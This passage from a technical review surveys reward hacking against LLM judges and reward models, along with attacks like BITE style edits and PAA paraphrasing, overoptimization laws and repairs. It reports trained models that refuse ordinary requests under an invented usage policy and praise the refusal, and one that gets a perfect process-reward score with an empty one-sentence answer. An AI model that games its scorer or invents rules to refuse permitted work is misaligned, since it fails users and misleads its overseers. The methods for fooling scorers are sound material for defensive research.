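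Shared errors are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had LLM judges choose the better of two responses and compared their mistakes. In a set of ten judges built from five open-weight models, the mistakes had an average correlation of 0.21. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

gives about 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlation among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

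The errors of a frontier judge and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, so a weaker judge may be a more independent check. But the open-weight judges were right only about two thirds of the time, so they may miss a real improvement. These correlations describe errors across many questions, and errors across rewrites of a single answer could be more correlated or less, so 0.56 can't simply go into the first formula.

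Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimising against one preference reward model often failed to raise the score from another trained on the same data, so even a similar model can expose some errors. But other errors appeared in every model of an ensemble. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement between scorers can reveal only the errors that differ between them.

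A text can pass this test and still be useless. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a small judge that reasons before it grades. The trained model learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred its output to a baseline model's in about 90% of creative writing comparisons, although anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the problem.

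### Undoing the edit

The reverse edit removes the change in wording from the winning rewrite, and the text is then scored again. If the score falls back, the gain came from the wording. The original text should be edited and rescored in the same way, because removing style can damage any answer.

Yang and colleagues ran this comparison on BITE, their method for choosing style edits against LLM judges, while testing defences. A language model removed the stylistic elements from both the original answers and BITE's versions before the judge graded them on the 9-point scale:

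| Questions | Original | Original, style removed | BITE | BITE, style removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 6.35 | 6.29 | 8.55 | 6.67 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.09 | 5.45 | 8.50 | 5.51 |

BITE's lead shrank from 2.20 to 0.38 points on AlpacaEval and from 2.41 to 0.06 on Arena-Hard. Most of the gain on AlpacaEval and nearly all of it on Arena-Hard therefore depended on features that a rewriter could remove.

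This shows where the gain came from but not whether it was deserved. On Arena-Hard, the original answers also lost 0.64 points, and they may have lost some useful formatting. In the treaty example, a good scorer should give a lower score when "1970" moves from the start of the answer back to the end.

The result may not hold for other texts either, because reversing an edit in the search's winning rewrites measures only the effect of removing a feature from texts that have it. Reber and colleagues found that this effect can differ substantially from the effect of adding the feature to texts that lack it.

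### Why PAA's rewrites transfer better than BITE's

Yang and colleagues tested whether rewrites that raised one judge's score also raised the scores of other judges. Success rates were mostly low and varied between judges. Rewrites optimised against Qwen3 worked comparatively well on other judges, but few rewrites optimised against those judges worked on Qwen3. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest target. Yang and colleagues suggest that other developers trained their models on Qwen3's outputs and so passed on its preferences, but they didn't test this.

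PAA's rewrites kept more of their effect. In the table, "matched" means that the same LLM reviewer guided the search and gave the final score, and "mismatched" means that they were different. The original papers averaged 2.7 across the five conferences, whose scales differ:

| Reviewer | Matched | Mismatched | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 31% |
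| Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 61% |

Part of this came from paraphrasing itself. Unguided paraphrases gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points at four of the conferences, so the mismatched gain of 0.5 in the Gemini row is barely more than an unguided paraphrase might achieve. The gains of 0.8 and 1.1 in the other rows are clearly larger.

PAA reports averages and BITE reports success rates, which may explain some of the contrast. If 30% of rewrites gained two points on a new judge and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.6 points, which looks like decent transfer, but the success rate would be only 30%, which looks poor.

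Some rewrites may also succeed by luck. PAA averages eight reviews of each paraphrase, while BITE usually acts on a single grade. A rewrite that won because of one generous grade would often fail if graded again, whether by a new judge or the original one. Yang and colleagues set the success rate on the original judge at 100% by definition, so their results don't show whether rewrites fail on a new judge because the first grade was lucky or because the judges differ.

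PAA's rewrites probably transfer better between judges than BITE's mainly because the edits are different. BITE adds emojis, JSON and invented citations, and some features had opposite effects on different judges' scores. PAA produces fluent academic prose, and an abstract that gets a high score from one LLM reviewer will probably get one from another. This could be because the reviewers share weaknesses, as the PAA paper concludes, but an abstract that was clearer or slightly overstated its claims would also transfer. BITE's poor transfer is fairly good evidence that it exploits quirks of individual judges, while PAA's better transfer fits shared errors and real improvement equally well.

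### Overoptimization

Researchers had often seen high rewards go with worse answers before anyone measured the effect carefully. The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's output against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

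They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-$n$ selection it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

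where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would come at about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores held up for longer.

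If the proxy's errors are random noise, only $V_q/(V_q+V_e)$ of any gain is real, as in the formula for a second scorer with unrelated errors. Such noise makes the real gain smaller than the score suggests but never makes the text worse, so the fall in quality must have another cause. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces texts unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, because that was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

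In a search over faithful rewrites, quality varies little between candidates, so most of the gain in score may be reward model error from the start. But the semantic filter also limits how far quality can fall, because the content has to stay the same. The score will probably rise while quality stays roughly constant, perhaps with some loss of readability, rather than collapsing.

Gao and colleagues list beam search among the methods they didn't test. Because it selects over several rounds, it can move further than best-of-$n$ with the same number of queries. Greedy search with four rounds of ten candidates can reach a divergence of $4(\ln 10 - 0.9) \approx 5.6$ from what the same number of random edits would produce, while picking the best of 40 gives 2.7. These figures don't determine where the peak would be, since Gao and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning reach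 it at very different divergences.

Later work found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning formula still fit, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. Liu and colleagues found overoptimization with LLM judges that grade without reasoning first. Most of the language models trained with these judges reached the maximum score of 9, but their scores from a stronger judge eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

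*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also accounts for the amount of training data. With $M$ preference comparisons and a divergence of $K$, the achievable real gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimization brings no more real gain without more data. Doubling the real gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion, if the law holds that far.

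### Process reward models: rewording and training

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested PRMs both ways. They first had GPT-4o edit solutions to mathematics problems and measured how the scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
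| Rephrase | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Make wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Make more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |

Plain rewording barely changed the scores, which counts against any general claim that learned scorers are fragile. This doesn't contradict Shihab and colleagues' results, because their most effective edits against PRMs added or reordered whole steps. The last row shows a different weakness, which is that Skywork's model deducted only 0.15 points on average for a false assumption.

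These were single edits, not the best of many. If the scores of one solution's paraphrases varied independently, with Skywork's mean and standard deviation, the best of 100 would gain about 0.1. Real paraphrases are related, so the gain would probably be smaller. But Tiwari and colleagues manually reviewed only the pairs whose score changed by more than 0.5 and excluded any with confounding factors, which may have removed some of the largest effects.

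They then used PRM scores as the only reward for training a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model trained with Qwen's PRM had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That answer could get a high reward because Qwen's PRM scores a whole answer by its lowest step score, and an answer with no mathematics contains no wrong step to lower it.

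To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

This reverse edit has the usual limits. Tiwari and colleagues don't report the effect of rephrasing the untrained model's solutions, so the 43% includes any drop in score that rephrasing would cause for any solution. The other 57% doesn't reflect better mathematics either, since almost none of the answers were right. The Skywork run shows that reward can rise without correctness. It doesn't show that training destroyed an ability, because the starting model was already too weak for these problems.

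The 43% also comes from a smaller PRM than the rewording results do. In a separate gradient-based attack, 100 optimised tokens raised the score for flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 on the smaller Skywork PRM, but only from 0.29 to 0.35 on the larger one. The larger PRM might also have lost less to style in training.

### From one text to a trained model

A search over rewrites changes one text, keeps its meaning and uses perhaps a few hundred queries. Training changes the model that writes the texts, so their content can change too. It also uses far more queries. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 graded responses in each. Because training reinforces what works across many prompts, a trick that works on only one answer is of very little use there, though it can still help a search.

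Some results of a search should still carry over to training. Liu et al. and Tiwari et al. both used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces or discourages each one according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean. A feature that adds half a standard deviation to the reward on most prompts is therefore reinforced consistently. To predict which features training will amplify, a developer can apply a search's edits unchanged to responses to new prompts and measure the average reward gain in standard deviations.

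The feature also has to occur in the model's own responses, because training can't reinforce what the model never writes. Triple spaces between words raise one Skywork reward model's score, but a language model that never writes them may never learn to. Lists and bold type are common, so training is much more likely to amplify them. No published study seems to have tested such predictions by searching first and training afterwards.

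We can infer much less about training from a search that finds nothing. Rewording hardly changed the larger PRMs' scores, yet training against Qwen's PRM still produced a perfect reward for an empty answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, scores from the stronger judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. A search with a working semantic filter would have rejected both the one-sentence non-answer and the refusal with an invented policy, because neither is a faithful rewrite of a good response.

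## Can a scorer be made to resist searched rewrites?

A developer who learns that rewording can raise a score can retrain the scorer, edit its weights or change how the system uses its scores. A convincing test of the repair runs a new search against the repaired scorer, because the next search will look for different rewrites from the ones that prompted the repair. The new search should have at least the original query budget and include some rewrite operators that were not used in the repair. The test should also check accuracy on ordinary texts, because a scorer that gave every text a 5 would resist every rewrite but be useless. Gains should be measured in standard deviations of the scores for ordinary responses, since a repair that merely halves all scores also halves the raw gains.

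### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained a preference reward model on responses with ratings, and added a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. For a response $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, and $\alpha$ was 10. The table compares the result with a reward model trained without the penalty. Each cell gives the standard model's figure first and the penalised model's second, in percent or percentage points:

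| Test set | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs | Fall under paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

On hard chat questions, the edits in reWordBench lowered the standard model's accuracy by 16.6 points and the penalised model's by 8.7. But more than half of that difference comes from the penalised model's lower accuracy on the unedited pairs. On safety questions, the penalised model was less accurate than the standard model both before and after the edits.

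The benefit carried over to edits not included in training. On hard chat, the fall under edits other than paraphrase shrank from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the fall under paraphrase barely changed. The penalty also worked better than adding the paraphrases to the training data with the original ratings, which left a fall of 12.9 points on hard chat.

A simplified calculation suggests which weaknesses such a penalty can remove. Suppose the reward model gives weight $v$ to some feature of wording, such as the amount of bold type, and would settle on $v_0$ without the penalty. Let $V$ be the feature's variance in the training data and $D$ the average squared change in it when a response is paraphrased. If the feature is unrelated to everything else in the response, the part of the loss that depends on $v$ is $V(v-v_0)^2 + \alpha D v^2$, and the best weight is

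$$v = \frac{v_0}{1+\alpha D/V}.$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and $D$ a tenth of $V$, the weight halves. If the paraphraser never changes the feature, $D$ is zero and the weight stays at $v_0$, so a search with different operators could still exploit that feature. The penalty also shrinks weights that reflect what readers really like, which may be why ordinary accuracy fell.

Wu and colleagues used the penalised model to pick the best of 64 responses, but didn't run a search against it. Another language model rated the penalised model's picks above the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. The penalised model therefore seems more reliable under some selection pressure, though the 64 responses differed in content as well as wording.

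### Adding discovered failures to the training data

Adversarial training looks for texts that the reward model overrates and then trains it to score them lower. In Adv-RM, the version developed by Bukharin and colleagues, the attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning against two preference reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

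where $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt, and $C$ is a constant chosen so that the second case always pays less than the first. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes. It found them in three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed 100% of the sampled attacks on a Skywork model, 83% on Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% on Nemotron 340B. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation.

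The developer then pairs each attack, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response as the chosen one. The developer adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trains a new reward model from scratch on all of it, and runs a new attacker against that model. After two rounds, the attacks stopped succeeding. Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, and a language model trained on the new reward model's scores kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final language model worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

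Adv-RM can't find a weakness that both reward models share. It also can't treat searched rewrites in the same way as its own attacks, since a faithful rewrite isn't worse than the original. Marking it as rejected would teach the reward model to penalise good paraphrases. The natural label is a tie, with a predicted preference of 50%. If the two scores differ by $\Delta$, the Bradley-Terry loss for a tie is

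$$\log\!\big(2\cosh(\Delta/2)\big) \approx \log 2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{8}$$

for small $\Delta$. This is nearly the same as the paraphrase penalty above, so a developer could combine the two methods by applying that penalty to rewrites found by search instead of to the first paraphrase a language model happens to write.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduce REFORM, which finds failures more cheaply because it doesn't need to train an attacker with reinforcement learning. To find bad responses with high scores, it takes a language model $\pi^-$ that prefers bad responses and lets the reward model guide its writing. At each position $i$, it considers the few most likely next tokens and picks the token $t$ that maximises

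$$r(x, y_{<i}t) + \alpha \log \pi^-(t \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The second term keeps the text fluent. A mirror-image procedure finds good responses with low scores. (In the published formula for that case, the fluency term has the wrong sign and would favour unlikely tokens.)

Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model was most confident, which enlarged the training data by about a tenth. They tested the retrained models on four fixed edits that make responses wordier, capitalise harmful words, repeat harmful phrases or misspell them. The edits usually lowered accuracy less than they had before retraining, although the models did slightly worse on capitalisation. On unedited pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs, each figure has a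 standard error of about two points. They do not claim that the method is robust to every style of paraphrase.

### Editing the reward head

A preference reward model usually computes its score as $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is the vector that represents the text in the last layer and $w$, the reward head, is a vector of weights. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change only $w$. They start with pairs of a good response and a flawed one of similar length and structure, and select those where the reward model prefers the flawed response. For each kind of flaw, the average of $h_{\text{flawed}} - h_{\text{good}}$ over these pairs gives a direction. If $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the space spanned by these directions, the new reward head is

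$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

Suppose $w = (3, 1)$ and the only direction found is $(1, 0)$. With $\alpha = 1$ the new head is $(0, 1)$, which gives the first feature no weight. With $\alpha = 1.25$ it is $(-0.75, 1)$, which penalises the feature. Liu and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 2.5 for their eight reward models, so every edited model penalises what it used to reward. A new search could try to exploit this by moving a text in the opposite direction.

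One of the flaws is the removal of caveats, which a search over rewrites might easily produce. A reward model based on Llama 3.2 scored the answer with its caveats intact higher in only 21% of pairs. The edit targeted the three or four kinds of flaw on which each reward model did worst. The paper reports an average improvement of 21.1 percentage points on these, but its results table implies 24.0. HARVE also beat fine-tuning on the same pairs for all eight models.

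The effect on other measures is less clear. According to the paper's text, accuracy on the other kinds of flaw rose for every model, but the table shows falls of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of the eight models. On RM-Bench, a separate test, the table shows an average rise of about 5 points, nearly half of it due to one model. Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when they chose $\alpha$, so those results are not fully independent evidence.

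A further experiment suggests that surface style is only part of the problem. Removing only the direction associated with long, elaborate answers lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest of each direction raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points.

### Repairing a process reward model

Shihab and Afrin tried to repair Qwen2.5-Math-PRM using the attacks from their quality-diversity search. These attacks aren't faithful rewrites, because they make correct answers wrong, but unusually, the researchers ran the search again after the repair. In a first version, training lowered the scores of the known attacks. A new search then found one exploit, down from 44 in the original search, and the largest gain fell from 0.294 to 0.001.

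The second version was stricter. Shihab and Afrin fixed the outcome measures in advance, took attacks from 53 problems, and ran matching searches on 54 other problems before and after the repair. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\lambda}{|A|}\sum_{(y,y')\in A}\max\!\big(0,\; S(x,y') - S(x,y) + m\big),$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks, $y$ is an original solution and $y'$ its attacked version. The first term holds the scores of unedited solutions near their old values. The second is zero only if the attacked version scores at least $m = 0.1$ below the original. (For faithful rewrites, setting $m$ to zero would make more sense, because the loss would then penalise a rewrite only for scoring higher than the original.)

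The share of problems with an exploit fell from 0.148 (8 of 54) to between 0.037 and 0.074 (2 to 4 of 54), depending on the training run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half its original size. The 95th percentile of the gains fell proportionally much more, from 0.146 to at most 0.034. The training therefore helps more with typical solutions than against an attacker who can choose which solution to submit.

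The repaired PRM also ranked solutions better. The probability that a correct solution outscored a corrupted one rose from 0.884 to between 0.915 and 0.935. But its scores became less accurate as estimates of correctness, because they rose for both good and bad solutions.

To find out whether the quality-diversity search had produced especially useful training data, Shihab and Afrin repeated the repair with attacks from other sources:

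| Source of the training attacks | Share of problems with an exploit | Average best gain |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.148 | 0.021 |
| Quality-diversity search | 0.037–0.074 | 0.006–0.009 |
| Random edits | 0.037 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Whole grid | 0.037 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Strongest attacks only | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| Unedited solutions only | 0.148 | 0.021 |

Training on 13 randomly found attacks worked at least as well as training on 20 from the quality-diversity search. Training on unedited solutions had no effect, so the benefit came from training on attacks, regardless of how they were found.

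The trial couldn't show whether the repair extends to new kinds of attack. Shihab and Afrin had planned to hold back one family of edits from training, but every exploit available for training came from that family, which inserts fake steps for checking the answer. New wordings of the edits exploited the scorer on only 3.7% of problems before the repair and 0% to 1.9% after it, too few to draw a conclusion.

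A simpler remedy is to change how the PRM combines its step scores. Taking the minimum instead of the mean stops added steps from raising the overall score, but a search can still raise it by rewording or deleting the lowest-scoring step. The minimum also gives a good solution a low score if the PRM wrongly scores a single step low. Multiplying the step scores would also stop added steps from raising the overall score, since no step scores above 1, but deleting almost any step would then raise it.

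### Why covering most attacks does not bound the worst

Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing a scorer against most known kinds of attack does not guarantee a proportional drop in the worst remaining gain. If all kinds of attack are equally severe and the repair completely fixes every kind but one, the worst gain is exactly as large as before, even if the repair covers 96% of the kinds.

Coverage does limit the average. If a repair brings a share $\rho$ of the kinds down to a gain of at most $\varepsilon$, and no other kind allows a gain above $U$ afterwards, then

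$$\text{average} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U, \qquad \text{worst} \le \max(\varepsilon, U).$$

Of the 25 kinds, 24 are at 0.02 or less and the last is at 0.294, so the average is at most 0.031. A search returns the highest score it can find, so its result depends more on the worst case than on the average. $U$ may also be larger than before the repair, because retraining a neural network can introduce new weaknesses.

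Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 kinds of attack. They set the severity of each kind and scaled the worst to 1. Repairing 82% of the grid left a worst case of 0.95, no better than repairing 55%. Repairing 96% lowered it to 0.62, and repairing all but one cell lowered it to 0.15.

To bound the worst case, a developer must know how far any possible attack can be from one already checked. If the gain can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every checked attack gains at most $\varepsilon$, and no attack is further than $r$ from a checked one, then the worst gain is at most $\varepsilon + Lr$. For the Qwen PRM, the estimated bound was 0.48 after checking the 20 most severe of the 25 kinds of edit, the same as after checking five, and it fell to 0.02 only after checking all 25. Even 0.02 isn't a guarantee, because two edits of the same kind can be worded very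 differently, and nobody knows the true value of $L$ for natural language.

### Defences at scoring time

Some defences leave the scorer unchanged and modify either the text before scoring or the score afterwards. Most of the evidence on them comes from studies of LLM judges.

One option is to paraphrase every text before scoring it, to try to undo the wording the search found. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reports that paraphrasing submissions only partially reduced the effect of its own attack, PAA. Yang and colleagues found that the style-removing rewrite that removed most of BITE's gains in grades also worked in pairwise comparisons. It cut BITE's lead over the original answers from 1.10 to 0.03 on AlpacaEval and from 1.55 to 0.07 on Arena-Hard.

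But those figures come from rewriting answers that BITE had already optimised. An attacker who searched with the rewriter in place would look for changes that it preserves, such as a different order of points or a slightly stronger claim. Yang and colleagues also note that rewriting adds cost, can distort normal answers and is inappropriate for tasks such as paper review.

Correcting the score for length and layout did much less. This method fits a regression that predicts the judge's score from simple style features, then subtracts the part predicted from style. BITE's lead on the 9-point scale stayed at 2.19 on AlpacaEval and fell from 2.41 to 2.19 on Arena-Hard. A more flexible, non-linear regression on all 18 style features in the study gave almost the same result.

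Randomising the judge's prompt worked better. Yang and colleagues wrote three versions of the prompt and used one at random at each step of the attack, which reduced the average gain from 3.11 to 1.77. They don't report whether the judge's ordinary grades became less reliable. An attacker able to make more queries could score each candidate several times and average out the variation between prompts.

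Detecting the rewrites seems harder than resisting them. A detector that caught every standard prompt injection caught none of BITE's answers. In another approach, a second model read the judge's explanations for signs that style had swayed the grade. On Arena-Hard, it flagged 2.8% of the explanations for BITE's answers and 6.4% of those for ordinary answers.

Averaging several scorers helps to the extent that their errors differ. If a search gains only by selecting rewrites with favorable scoring errors, averaging scorers equivalent to $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones divides its expected gain by $\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. The ten judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, so averaging them would cut the gain to 54% of what it would be against a single judge, and adding more such judges could not bring it below 46%. Their three frontier judges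 were equivalent to only 1.4, so using all three instead of one would remove only 16% of the gain. These estimates assume that the judges' errors are as correlated with each other on rewrites of one text as they are on different questions.

A system can also subtract a penalty when the scorers disagree. Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement between two preference reward models relates to quality. The correlation was −0.70 for Adv-RM's attacks, which made disagreement a good warning sign, but only −0.05 for ordinary responses. Faithful rewrites are probably more like ordinary responses than like Adv-RM's gibberish, in which case the penalty would mostly add noise.

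The last option is to reveal less, by rounding the scores or limiting the number of queries. Rounding can hide small steps. If three edits each add 0.3 to a score of 6.0 and the system returns whole numbers, no single edit shows any effect, and a search has to combine two to get a 7. But BITE succeeded with whole-number grades and even with win-or-lose verdicts, in 25 rounds, so coarse scores alone are a weak defence. If the scorer's output also varies from run to run, repeated queries can recover what rounding hides, though the search then needs more of them. Nobody in the work discussed here tested rounding as a defence by comparing the same scorer with and without it. Rounding also doesn't help when the optimiser is the developer's own training process, which needs the full score.

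### Which remedies met the standard

| Remedy | Scorer | Fresh search after the repair | New kinds of edit in the test | Performance on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase penalty | preference reward model | no | yes, but fixed | fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points |
| Adv-RM | preference reward models | yes | no, same attack method | rose by 0.7 points |
| REFORM | preference reward models | no | yes, but fixed | fell by 0.6 and 1.7 points |
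| HARVE | preference reward models | no | yes, but fixed | RM-Bench rose on average |
| Training on attacks | process reward model | yes, same budget | too few exploits to tell | ranking improved, calibration worsened |
| Style removal | LLM judges | no | no | grades fell by 0.06 and 0.64 |
| Random judge prompts | LLM judge | yes | no | not reported |

None of these methods fully met the standard. Adv-RM and the PRM repair came closest, but both searched for bad answers with high scores, so neither result shows how the repaired scorer would treat faithful rewrites. Paraphrase training addresses faithful rewrites directly, but it has never been tested against a search.

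That experiment would take fairly little compute. At 161 queries per answer, as in the earlier example, a beam search on 100 answers against both the standard and the penalised reward model would take about 32,000 queries. The search would need operators that the training paraphrases don't cover, such as changes of layout and spacing.
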